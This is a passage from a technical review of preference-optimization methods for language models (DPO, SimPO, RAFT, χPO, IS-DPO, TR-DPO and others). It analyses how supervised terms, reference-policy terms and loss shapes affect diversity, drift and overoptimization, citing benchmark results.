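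RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, and its KL from the starting model also rose faster. Its entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, dropped quickly. Its progress then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues think the low-entropy policy no longer tried enough different ways of solving a problem. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this account. In its experiments, entropy fell most when models trained only on tokens with a zero or positive advantage, and stayed high when they trained only on tokens with a zero or negative advantage.

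The supervised loss does not inherently reduce diversity. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), plain supervised fine-tuning moved models' diversity towards that of their training data, whether it started too low or too high. In principle, a filter that keeps every correct answer also preserves the relative frequencies of the correct solutions.

When RAFT trains on a small sample of answers, it doesn't preserve the balance between different correct solutions. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions that the model finds equally often, and by chance three of its four answers use the first. RAFT trains on all four and shifts towards the first solution. The next sample comes from the new policy, so nothing restores the balance, and the second solution may eventually disappear. GRPO makes no reward-driven update when all four answers are correct, because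 none of them is better than the average. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that RAFT's gradient widens the advantage of reasoning paths that are already likely. It proposes discarding samples that the current model finds too easy, or adding a KL penalty.

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct answers from the base model avoids this cycle. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that the target is then always the base model with its wrong answers removed. A small set can still misrepresent that target, but the error doesn't compound over successive rounds.

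Training on wrong answers helps only if the method chooses them well. On Llama, plain REINFORCE, which trained on both correct and incorrect answers, reached only 24.2%, less than RAFT. Its training reward improved considerably when Xiong and colleagues removed prompts on which every answer was wrong. When they also removed prompts on which every answer was correct, it matched GRPO, scoring 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, and they report that it did so with less KL.

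A tighter limit on each update can make the loss of diversity worse. With a cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.90 can rise to 1. The cap restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. When Xiong and colleagues raised it to 28% for Llama, entropy became more stable and RAFT++ performed better late in training.

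## Ablations of the supervised term

Experiments on pairwise methods test the SFT term more directly than those on RRHF. With the preference pairs held fixed, adding the term to DPO improved translation and mathematical reasoning. Adding it to SimPO lowered the model's win rate on a chat benchmark by 12 percentage points but restored much of the arithmetic ability lost in SimPO training. In the experiments that tracked the probability of chosen answers, the term kept it high. None of these experiments compared KL with and without the term, so its effect on drift is less certain than its effect on quality.

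### How the term changes an update

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO loss into a part that raises the chosen answer's probability and a part that lowers the rejected one's, with a single shared weight. If an SFT term of weight λ is added for the chosen answer, one pair moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$(\beta w + \lambda)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \beta w\,\nabla \ln \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

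where w is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns the pair.

For a single pair, changing β alone only rescales this step. Across a batch, it also changes how much each pair counts, which can slightly change the direction of the total step, but the upward and downward pushes within each pair stay equal. The SFT term makes the upward push larger. Because λ stays constant while w shrinks, the SFT term dominates late in training.

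In the earlier example with the tokens No, Never and Yes, training on No over Never moved the hidden vector in the direction (0, 1), which made Yes more probable. The supervised gradient for No is its token vector minus the policy's average token vector. At the starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, this is (−0.20, −0.05), which instead points away from Yes. At that point, λ must be about 1.2 times βw to keep No from losing probability. Once No has fallen to 0.30, the supervised gradient is more than seven times as long, and a λ of 0.28 times βw is enough. A small λ can therefore allow some displacement before it stops the fall.

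### Which answers to imitate

An SFT term limits drift directly only if it trains on the reference policy's own answers. Most of the experiments use the dataset's chosen answers instead. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) derives an SFT term that trains on chosen answers. Its method, CPO, drops the reference policy from the DPO loss and constrains the forward KL from an ideal policy that always gives the chosen answer. That constraint reduces to ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers.

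Human demonstrations are a third option for the supervised term. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compared them with a model's own best answers. The original SLiC loss has no reference policy and relies on an SFT term to keep the model near its starting point. Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts, using pairs formed from eight of its own summaries of each post. A ranking model ordered the summaries and later judged the trained model's summaries against human-written ones. The trained model won 86.2% of these comparisons when the SFT term used human summaries, and 85.5% when it used the model's own best summaries. When a separate reward model ordered the pairs, using the model's own summaries in the SFT term gave a slightly higher win rate than using human ones (83.5% against 82.4%).

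The choice of target therefore mattered little here. However, in the first comparison the judge also supplied the training signal, so its scores can't rule out overoptimization. Zhao and colleagues didn't run SLiC-HF without the SFT term. They mention that a KL penalty performed similarly in earlier work.

The SFT term also failed to stabilize one version of SLiC-HF. Zhao and colleagues trained it directly on human-labelled pairs of summaries, many written by other models, with human summaries as the SFT target. The ranking loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. They got a usable model, with a win rate of 82.9%, by using the ranking model to pick a checkpoint. Its summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 27 for the human ones.

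Human answers can also be worse than the model's own. Xu and colleagues used two automatic evaluators to compare human reference translations with those of ALMA-13B, an open translation model. For translations into English, one evaluator scored the model's translation higher than the human reference 73% of the time. An SFT term on the human references would often have trained the model to translate worse. Xu and colleagues instead used the highest-scoring of three translations, by ALMA, GPT-4 and a human, as the chosen answer.

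### What a weight of 1 means

We can tell little about an SFT term's strength from its stated weight unless we also know β and whether the term is divided by the answer's length. The table below compares three experiments that add the term to DPO, for a chosen answer of 200 tokens. The last column gives the SFT term's push on that answer at the start of training, as a multiple of DPO's. One of the experiments comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024).

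| Experiment | Stated weight | Divided by length | Relative push at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, chat | 0.005 × β | no | 0.01 |
| Pang and colleagues, mathematics | 1 | yes | 0.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, translation | 1 | no | 20 |

These ratios come from the printed formulas, and the code may differ. If Liu and colleagues' code used 0.005 as the whole weight, with a β of 0.01, the two pushes would have been equal at the start of training.

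Dividing by length stops long answers from dominating the SFT term, but it also weakens the term relative to the DPO loss, which isn't divided. The ratio in the second row is 0.1 for the 200-token answer and would be 0.01 for a 2,000-token solution. The ratio rises during training, and for the 200-token answer the SFT and DPO pushes become equal once the implicit reward gives the labelled choice a probability of 95%.

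### Adding the term to DPO

Pang et al. and Xu et al. each trained one starting model three ways: with supervised training on the chosen answers, with DPO, and with both losses together. The first three rows below give accuracy in percent, and the last two give scores from the translation evaluator KIWI-XXL.

| Task | Start | SFT alone | DPO | DPO + SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic problems | 55.6 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
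| MATH, competition problems | 12.5 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Translation into English | 81.50 | 81.99 | 81.36 | 82.42 |
| Translation from English | 82.66 | 82.42 | 82.07 | 84.74 |

Combining the supervised and DPO losses worked best on every task. When translating from English, each loss alone made the model slightly worse, but together they improved it by about two points. Supervised training alone gave most of the gain on MATH, and DPO alone gave most of the gain on ARC-Challenge.

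Pang and colleagues used Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat, sampling 20 to 30 solutions to each problem and pairing those that reached the right answer with those that didn't. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions lost probability under DPO alone but gained it with the SFT term. Supervised training before DPO, instead of adding the SFT term, gave 60.3% on GSM8K, slightly less than DPO alone. The preference loss was also necessary, because supervised training on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, since the two kinds of solution look alike.

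These results are strong because the test checks the final answer against a known solution, with no reward model or judge to distort the score. But they cover only the first round of training. Pang and colleagues repeated the procedure with new samples and reached 81.6% on GSM8K after four rounds, but didn't run the later rounds without the SFT term. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference policy, so nothing kept the final model close to the original one.

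Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B on about 20,000 sets of translations in ten language directions. Adding the SFT term to DPO raised scores by 2.67 points for translation from English and 1.06 points for translation into English. According to published estimates they cite, human judges would agree with a difference of 2.67 points more than 90% of the time, and with one of 1.06 points about 75% of the time. The evaluators that produced these scores had also selected the preferred translations used in training, so the scores are less independent than a check against exact answers. A smaller evaluator that took no part in the selection also favoured DPO with the SFT term over DPO alone, by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

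CPO, which has the SFT term but no reference policy, scored 82.43 translating into English and 85.74 translating from English. It did at least as well as DPO with the SFT term added and used half the memory for model weights. Removing either part of the CPO loss made the results worse.

The gains in chat were much smaller. Liu and colleagues followed the recipes of two openly released chat models, both called Zephyr, with and without the SFT term, and kept the other settings the same. One recipe starts from Mistral-7B and uses UltraFeedback, and the other starts from Gemma-7B and uses a mixture of about 7,000 pairs.

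| Measure | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: with SFT term | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preference, held-out prompts | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

All six comparisons favour the SFT term, but some differences are tiny. The GPT-4 preferences come from only 150 prompts per model, so sampling error alone could shift them by about four points. In both series, chosen answers kept a clearly higher probability when the term was included. Liu and colleagues treat the fall in this probability under DPO as a sign of overoptimization, although some fall would occur even under ideal training.

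A further test on the Gemma model used an SFT term divided by length and given a weight of 0.2. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.3% with DPO to 49.9%. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on the easier ARC questions but fell by 0.2 on the harder ones. The two methods tied at 54.2% on a set of short programming problems, but the SFT term added 2.4 points on a stricter version of the set.

### Reasoning chains and near-identical pairs

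*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains these gains in reasoning by saying that DPO teaches a model to tell good solutions from bad ones but not necessarily to write them. It suggests that the chosen solution may be too unlike the model's own for DPO to help. That suggestion doesn't fit the experiment well, because the model had written nearly all of the chosen solutions itself.

Similarity within each pair is a more likely cause. If a correct and an incorrect solution begin with the same 50 tokens, the probabilities of those tokens cancel out of the DPO margin. DPO then does not directly raise their probabilities, which can fall as training on the later tokens changes the model's weights. The SFT term trains every token of the correct solution, including the shared ones. Sampled solutions rarely share a long opening word for word, but similar steps also partly cancel.

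The translation pairs were also close in quality, since Xu and colleagues deliberately used good but imperfect translations as the rejected answers. In one test, they replaced these with copies of the chosen translation that had some words deleted or swapped. CPO's score for translation from English then fell from 85.74 to 83.13, only slightly above the starting model's 82.66, so the model learned little from these near-copies. The SFT term may have prevented them from doing harm, but Xu and colleagues didn't train on them without the term, so its contribution is uncertain.

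Pang and colleagues sampled nearly all their answers from the model being trained, and they say it is unclear whether the SFT term is necessary when the pairs come from other sources. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the term can still help. GPT-4 or a human wrote more than half of their chosen translations, and DPO alone did not improve the model.

Filtering out preference pairs that are too similar may work better than adding a supervised term, as it did in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues.

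DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), is a more selective remedy. It subtracts a penalty from the margin h in the DPO loss:

$$\lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen answer is at least as probable as it is under the reference policy. Below that level, the upward push on the chosen answer becomes (1 + λ) times the downward push on the rejected one. Unlike an SFT term, the penalty does not push the chosen answer's probability above the reference level.

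The penalty applies only when the policy gives the good answer a lower probability than the reference policy does, so it is a weaker safeguard than an SFT term in Liu and colleagues' three-answer example. The reference policy gives the good answer 45% of the time. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the good answer and the unseen bad one has no DPO loss and incurs no penalty, because 50% is above 45%. The penalty does rule out the policy that gives the good answer only 1% of the time.

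### When the term lowers chat quality

ORPO combines supervised and preference training in a single stage and has no reference policy. *RainbowPO* (2024) writes its loss as

$$-\ln p_w - \lambda \ln \sigma\!\left(\ln \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \ln \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

where p_w and p_l are the exponentials of the chosen and rejected answers' average log-probabilities per token. The first part is the SFT term, and the second compares the odds of the two answers.

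*ORPO* (2024), which introduced the method, argues that a ratio of probabilities would suppress rejected answers too strongly when a model is still learning the task. Suppose the chosen answer's probability, p_w, is 0.6. Making it three times the rejected answer's probability, p_l, requires lowering p_l to 0.2. Making the chosen answer's odds three times the rejected answer's odds requires lowering p_l only to 0.33. With an odds ratio, the preference loss therefore flattens sooner and leaves more of the training to the SFT term.

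*SimPO* (2024) compares ORPO with other methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. This model generated the answers, and a reward model ranked them. The SimPO method has no SFT term, and its loss includes a fixed target margin between the scores of the two answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged the chat answers.

| Method | SFT term | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
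| before training | – | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.9% | 68.2% |
| CPO | yes | 34.1% | 67.8% |
| ORPO | yes | 38.1% | 66.7% |
| RRHF | yes | 37.9% | 58.7% |
| KTO | no | 34.1% | 66.4% |
| IPO | no | 46.8% | 56.3% |
| DPO | no | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| SimPO | no | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| SimPO + SFT term | yes | 41.4% | 64.1% |

Most methods with an SFT term kept their arithmetic ability but gained less in chat. The SFT term can't fully explain this pattern, because the methods differ in other ways. RRHF lost ten points on GSM8K despite having the term, while KTO, which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad, lost only two without it.

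The last two rows are a direct ablation. Adding the supervised term to SimPO lowered the chat win rate from 53.7% to 41.4% and raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1%. The appendix that reports this test doesn't give the term's weight, so a smaller weight might have reduced the win rate less. The tiny weight that Liu and colleagues used with DPO did no visible harm to chat performance.

A lower learning rate gave a better trade-off than the SFT term. The SimPO researchers trained the same model at half the learning rate, without the term. Its chat win rate was 44.6%, and it scored 77.0% on a different version of the GSM8K test, where the starting model scored 78.5% and the original SimPO model 57.4%. The lower rate kept 67% of the gain in chat and avoided 93% of the loss in arithmetic, while the SFT term kept 56% and avoided 64%. The two arithmetic tests aren't identical, but the gap between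 the two methods is large enough to suggest that much of the term's benefit here came from changing the model less.

The starting model matters as well. Gemma-2-9B-it kept its arithmetic ability when trained with SimPO without an SFT term, and the learning rate had little effect. The trained model also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. So SimPO's advantage in chat, at least on Gemma, wasn't just an artifact of the automatic judge.

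The SFT term may affect chat and mathematics differently because the chosen answers differ in how much room they leave for improvement. A correct solution in mathematics is already close to the best possible answer, so imitating it does little harm. In chat, the chosen answer is only the best of a few samples, and a good preference method can train the policy to write something better than any of them. An SFT term limits that improvement by pulling the policy toward the chosen answer. It should do less harm if the chosen answers are much better than the model's own, as some of the GPT-4 translations were. No experiment here varies the quality of the chosen answers while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

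### Probable chosen answers and drift

A policy can give chosen answers a higher probability and still be further from the reference policy. In the three-summary example, a policy that always gives the chosen summary B minimizes the SFT term, but its reverse KL is 0.94, compared with 0.19 for the policy that gives B 69% of the time. The SFT term does favour both of these over the policy that gives the empty summary half the time, whose KL is 1.73. That policy has the same DPO loss as the 69% policy, but it gives B half as often, which adds 0.69λ to the SFT term.

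If the supervised term has a weight of 1 and is divided by answer length, halving the probability of a 200-token answer adds only 0.0035 to the loss. The term can therefore allow a substantial shift towards other answers, especially if that shift lowers the preference loss.

Liu et al. and Pang et al. report both the probability of chosen answers and the quality of new ones, but not KL. Xu et al. report only quality when they compare the losses. The SimPO paper plots a KL estimate for SimPO and DPO, but not for the version with an SFT term, and only on preferred answers. An estimate on preferred answers would be a poor test of the SFT term, because the term directly raises the probability of those answers.

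## Ablations of the reference policy term

Unlike an SFT term, which pulls the policy towards particular answers, the reference term compares the policy with the model it started from. Researchers have varied the term's strength, removed it, changed the function through which it enters the loss, and updated the reference to follow the policy during training. Making the term ten times weaker ruined a small summarization model, yet SimPO, which has no reference term, does better than DPO on chat benchmarks. Changing the function made long training much safer but barely improved the best result. In some experiments with a moving reference, policies gave better answers at a higher KL from the starting point, so that distance alone is a poor measure of the risk of overoptimization.

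### Changing β

DPO assigns a labelled choice a 95% probability when the margin reaches 2.9/β, which is 59 nats at β = 0.05 and 589 nats at β = 0.005. Huang and colleagues tried both values when they trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline's. After one pass through the data, DPO won 55.8% of the comparisons with the larger β and 14.7% with the smaller one. After four passes, the win rates had fallen to 38.0% and 0.5%, so the larger β slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

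DPO uses one β for every pair. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust it pair by pair, in a method they call ε-DPO. They first estimate what the policy would look like if β were slightly different. The formula for the best KL-regularized policy makes this possible without further training, because the optimum at β/λ is a mixture of the optimum at β and the reference policy:

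$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

A λ just above 1 corresponds to a slightly smaller β. ε-DPO treats the current policy as the optimum at the current β and applies the mixture token by token. If a smaller β would raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one and a larger β would lower them, the method uses the smaller β for that pair. If the effects are reversed, it uses the larger β. Otherwise, it leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

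For whole answers, the log odds under the mixture are the reference policy's log odds plus λh, where h is the DPO margin. A smaller β therefore helps exactly when h is positive, meaning the policy already favours the preferred answer more than the reference policy did. The token-by-token version differs somewhat because it renormalizes at every token, but Lee and colleagues found smaller average margins on the pairs for which the rule raises β. So ε-DPO loosens the restraint on pairs the policy has learned and raises β on the others, which also makes their gradient larger. An earlier method, β-DPO, does roughly the opposite, since it uses a larger β when margins are wide, and it adjusts β only for whole batches.

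The table gives scores for two instruction-tuned models after training on UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-adjusted.

| Method | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 17.1% | 12.6% | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 16.3% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 21.0% | 44.7% | 33.8% |
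| ε-DPO | 35.6% | 17.2% | 46.4% | 36.7% |

β-DPO scored 43.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with the Llama model. ε-DPO beat DPO in every column, though its gain on Arena-Hard with Mistral was under one point. Lee and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from earlier reports instead of rerunning them, so small differences mean little.

Some of ε-DPO's gain may come from moving further from the reference policy. When Lee and colleagues allowed larger adjustments to β on the Llama model, the forward KL and the AlpacaEval score both rose faster. They also trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues with β between 0.01 and 0.5 and plotted KL against win rates measured with PairRM, a small model that compares answers. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's.

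### Removing the reference policy

SimPO replaces the log ratio with the policy's own average log-probability per token:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant γ is the target margin. In DPO, the reference policy slows drift and also supplies a baseline for each answer. Long answers tend to have lower probabilities, and dividing by the reference probability largely cancels this disadvantage. SimPO has no such baseline, so it divides the log-probability by the answer's length instead, as RRHF does.

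DPO's baseline can mislead when the reference policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the gap is 20 nats, which is quite possible for answers of a few hundred tokens. Once training has made the two answers equally probable, the margin relative to the reference is 20. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss then assigns the labelled choice a probability of 88%, and the weight on the pair's update has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy is still no more likely to write the better answer than the worse one. If the reference policy instead favours the better answer by 20 nats, the pair starts with a weight of 0.5 even though it needs no correction. In SimPO, the weight depends only on the policy's current scores, and for two equally probable answers of equal length it is σ(γ), which is more than 0.5.

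SimPO scores higher than DPO in every column of the table above. But this isn't a clean ablation of the reference policy, because SimPO also divides by length and adds the target margin.

SimPO has no reference policy, but its loss still restrains training somewhat because it flattens as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows. With β = 10 and γ = 3, the modeled preference probability reaches 95% once the average log-probabilities differ by 0.59 per token, or 119 nats in total for two answers of 200 tokens. DPO reaches 95% when the gap has grown by 29 nats relative to the reference policy at β = 0.1, or by 294 nats at β = 0.01, so SimPO's loss flattens sooner than that of DPO with a weak reference term. The target margin γ weakens SimPO's restraint, since a gap of 59 nats would be enough without it. Even with the margin and the division by length, SimPO, like DPO, does not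 fix the combined probability of the two answers.

The learning rate and the length of training probably matter more. SimPO's recipes use learning rates of about one millionth or less and one pass through the data. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so 500 steps at one millionth can change any weight by no more than about 0.0005. Small changes in the weights can still change the answers a lot, however. The SimPO paper reports a fairly small estimated KL divergence on preferred answers, though that estimate could miss new kinds of answers that only the trained policy writes. Halving the learning rate avoided most of the damage to the Llama model's arithmetic, which is clearer evidence that step size matters.

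### Changing the shape of the loss

Other methods keep the reference policy but change how the loss uses it. Let t be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The implicit reward is β ln t in DPO, β(t + ln t) in χPO (the chi-squared method), and β(ln t)/t in SquaredPO. The next table shows how far one answer's log-probability would have to move, with the other answer's unchanged and β = 0.01, before the labelled choice has a 95% probability under each loss.

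| Loss | Raising only the preferred answer | Lowering only the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 294 nats | 294 nats |
| χPO | 5.7 nats | 293 nats |
| SquaredPO | impossible | 4.2 nats |

χPO flattens quickly when the preferred answer becomes more probable but is nearly identical to DPO when the rejected answer becomes less probable. In SquaredPO, (ln t)/t reaches its maximum of 0.37 at t = 2.7, so there is no incentive to raise the preferred answer any further than that. It only takes a 69-fold fall in the rejected answer to flatten the loss.

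These figures are for the losses as written, but Huang and colleagues had to modify χPO for stability in their experiments. Pipano and colleagues compared all three losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also using Reddit summaries. The next table gives win rates from both experiments, against a baseline for Pythia and against the starting model for Llama.

| Model | β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
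|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.01 | 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.01 | 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
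| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.01 | 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

The new losses made a large difference when training was long or β was small. At the usual setting for DPO, one pass with β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO was within the noise. χPO still declined with more training at that β, losing eight points between the second and fourth passes. Huang and colleagues, who call their experiments preliminary, found a much lower KL under χPO than under DPO at the same β.

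The Llama experiments mainly test whether training does harm, because no method clearly improved on the starting model. After one pass, the three trained models scored almost the same on general benchmarks, with length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores between 29.2% and 29.6%. Pipano and colleagues tracked the log ratios of preferred answers but not KL, and they trained only a small set of added weights. They used standard DPO settings, so tuning might improve SquaredPO's results.

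### Weighting pairs by their current probability

The DPO loss can also be viewed as a push on each pair plus a resistance to moving. Near the start of training, where the margin h is small, the loss on a pair is approximately

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta h) \;\approx\; \ln 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}$$

The second term widens the gap between the answers in a pair, and the third, the average of h², counteracts this. If the pairs came from the current policy, the gradient of the third term would be proportional to the gradient of the reverse KL, so the term would act as a KL penalty. DPO's pairs are collected before training, so this holds only while the policy stays close to the reference policy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, checked this on a problem with four possible answers.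 As β fell, the gradient of the third term aligned less and less with the KL gradient, and for small β it could point against it.

Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight, which corrects for the difference between the policy that wrote the answers and the current one:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

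A cap stops a few pairs with huge weights from dominating. In the three-summary example, the good policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.30 and 0.69, and its weight on the pair is 0.88. The bad policy gives them 0.15 and 0.345 and writes the empty summary half the time. Its weight is 0.22, so further updates on the pair are about a quarter as strong as under the good policy, even though the DPO loss is the same. As the answers in the data lose probability, training on them gradually stops. But a smaller weight can't undo displacement that has already happened. The method also assumes that the reference policy wrote the answers.

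Nguyen and colleagues tested for overoptimization with Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries. A gold reward model labelled the pairs and later judged the trained models' summaries against the preferred ones in the data. At β = 0.01, plain DPO, DPO with an SFT term and DPO with a length correction peaked after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. χPO and IS-DPO avoided this decline. IS-DPO's KL levelled off at about 30 nats without a judge to decide when to stop training.

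At β = 0.1, IS-DPO drifted further than the other methods and had a higher win rate, so its benefit can't come only from keeping the policy closer to its starting point. The cap setting with the highest win rate, about 92%, also had the highest KL.

On Anthropic's dialogues, with β = 0.05 and one pass over the training data, GPT-4 chose IS-DPO's answers over the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO, 67.2% for χPO and 66.5% for DPO with an SFT term. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO scored 6.9%, IS-DPO 6.3% and DPO 5.8%. The summarization results favor IS-DPO more strongly than these small gaps do, but the judge used there also defined the training labels, so that evaluation can't reveal the judge's errors.

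### Letting the reference policy follow

The methods so far measure drift from a fixed model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference policy during training instead. Their soft update mixes the policy's weights into the reference policy's weights after every step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

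The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Applying the soft and hard updates to DPO, IPO and KTO gives TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO. The "TR" stands for trust region, after methods that also limit each step without limiting total drift.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that as the margin on a pair grows, the slope and curvature of the DPO loss both shrink towards zero. If the preferred answer has already begun to lose probability, the loss then does little to reverse the fall. Moving the reference policy brings the margin back towards zero, where the loss is steep again. They tested this on the toy problem from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, averaging over 100 runs. DPO and IPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO and TR-IPO moved it away from those sequences and made the preferred one more likely.

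With the soft update at α = 0.8, the value Gorbatovski and colleagues used for Llama, the reference policy lags behind the policy by a quarter of a step on average. The two are then almost identical, so every margin is close to zero and every pair has an update weight near 0.5, whether or not the policy already orders it correctly. By this arithmetic, frequent soft updates nearly remove the reference policy from the loss. The learning rate and the length of training then have to limit the total drift, as in SimPO.

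The Llama results below are length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2. The first model had only supervised fine-tuning before preference training, and the second was Meta's instruction-tuned version. The hard update copied the policy every 32 steps.

| Starting model and loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
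| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

The gains are large for DPO and IPO on the first model. The scores for the fixed reference come from the SimPO paper, so training details could explain some of the difference. When training started from the instruction-tuned model, TR-DPO with hard updates scored 32.4% on Arena-Hard, no better than DPO's 32.6%.

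Gorbatovski and colleagues got more mixed results when they compared TR-DPO with their own DPO baselines on Pythia models. With GPT-4 as the judge of summaries from the 6.9-billion-parameter models, TR-DPO beat DPO by 49.4% to 41.0% under hard updates but lost by 47.8% to 40.0% under soft updates. At 12 billion parameters, DPO did slightly better than both versions of TR-DPO.

They also measured KL for the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues, at several values of β. GPT-4 scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. At low KL, a moving reference made no difference. At higher KL, the ordinary methods got worse, while the versions with a moving reference kept improving and reached higher peaks. Lowering β while keeping the reference fixed didn't match these results.

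Lee and colleagues found a worse trade-off between drift and win rate with Gemma 2 2B. Both versions of TR-DPO drifted further than DPO and ε-DPO, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. A moving reference allowed more drift in both experiments, but whether that drift improves the answers seems to depend on the model, the settings and perhaps the judge.

### Resets and a smaller β

In theory, repeated resets of the reference policy should be no safer than a smaller β, because k completed stages lead to the optimum of a single stage with penalty weight β/k:

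$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}\, e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \ldots \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{kr/\beta}$$

In the three-summary example, one stage at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11. Multiplying these by 1, e and e³ and rescaling gives 0.08, 0.38 and 0.54, which is the optimum for β = 0.5. True quality falls from 0.46 to −0.15, as it would with the smaller β.

Pairwise losses also let changes accumulate when the reference is updated between stages. If people prefer one answer to another with probability p, each completed stage of DPO adds ln(p/(1−p))/β to the log odds of the preferred answer. IPO adds its target margin of 1/(2τ) in every stage, so k stages add k/(2τ). With a moving reference, IPO therefore limits how much the margin grows per stage, but not its total size.

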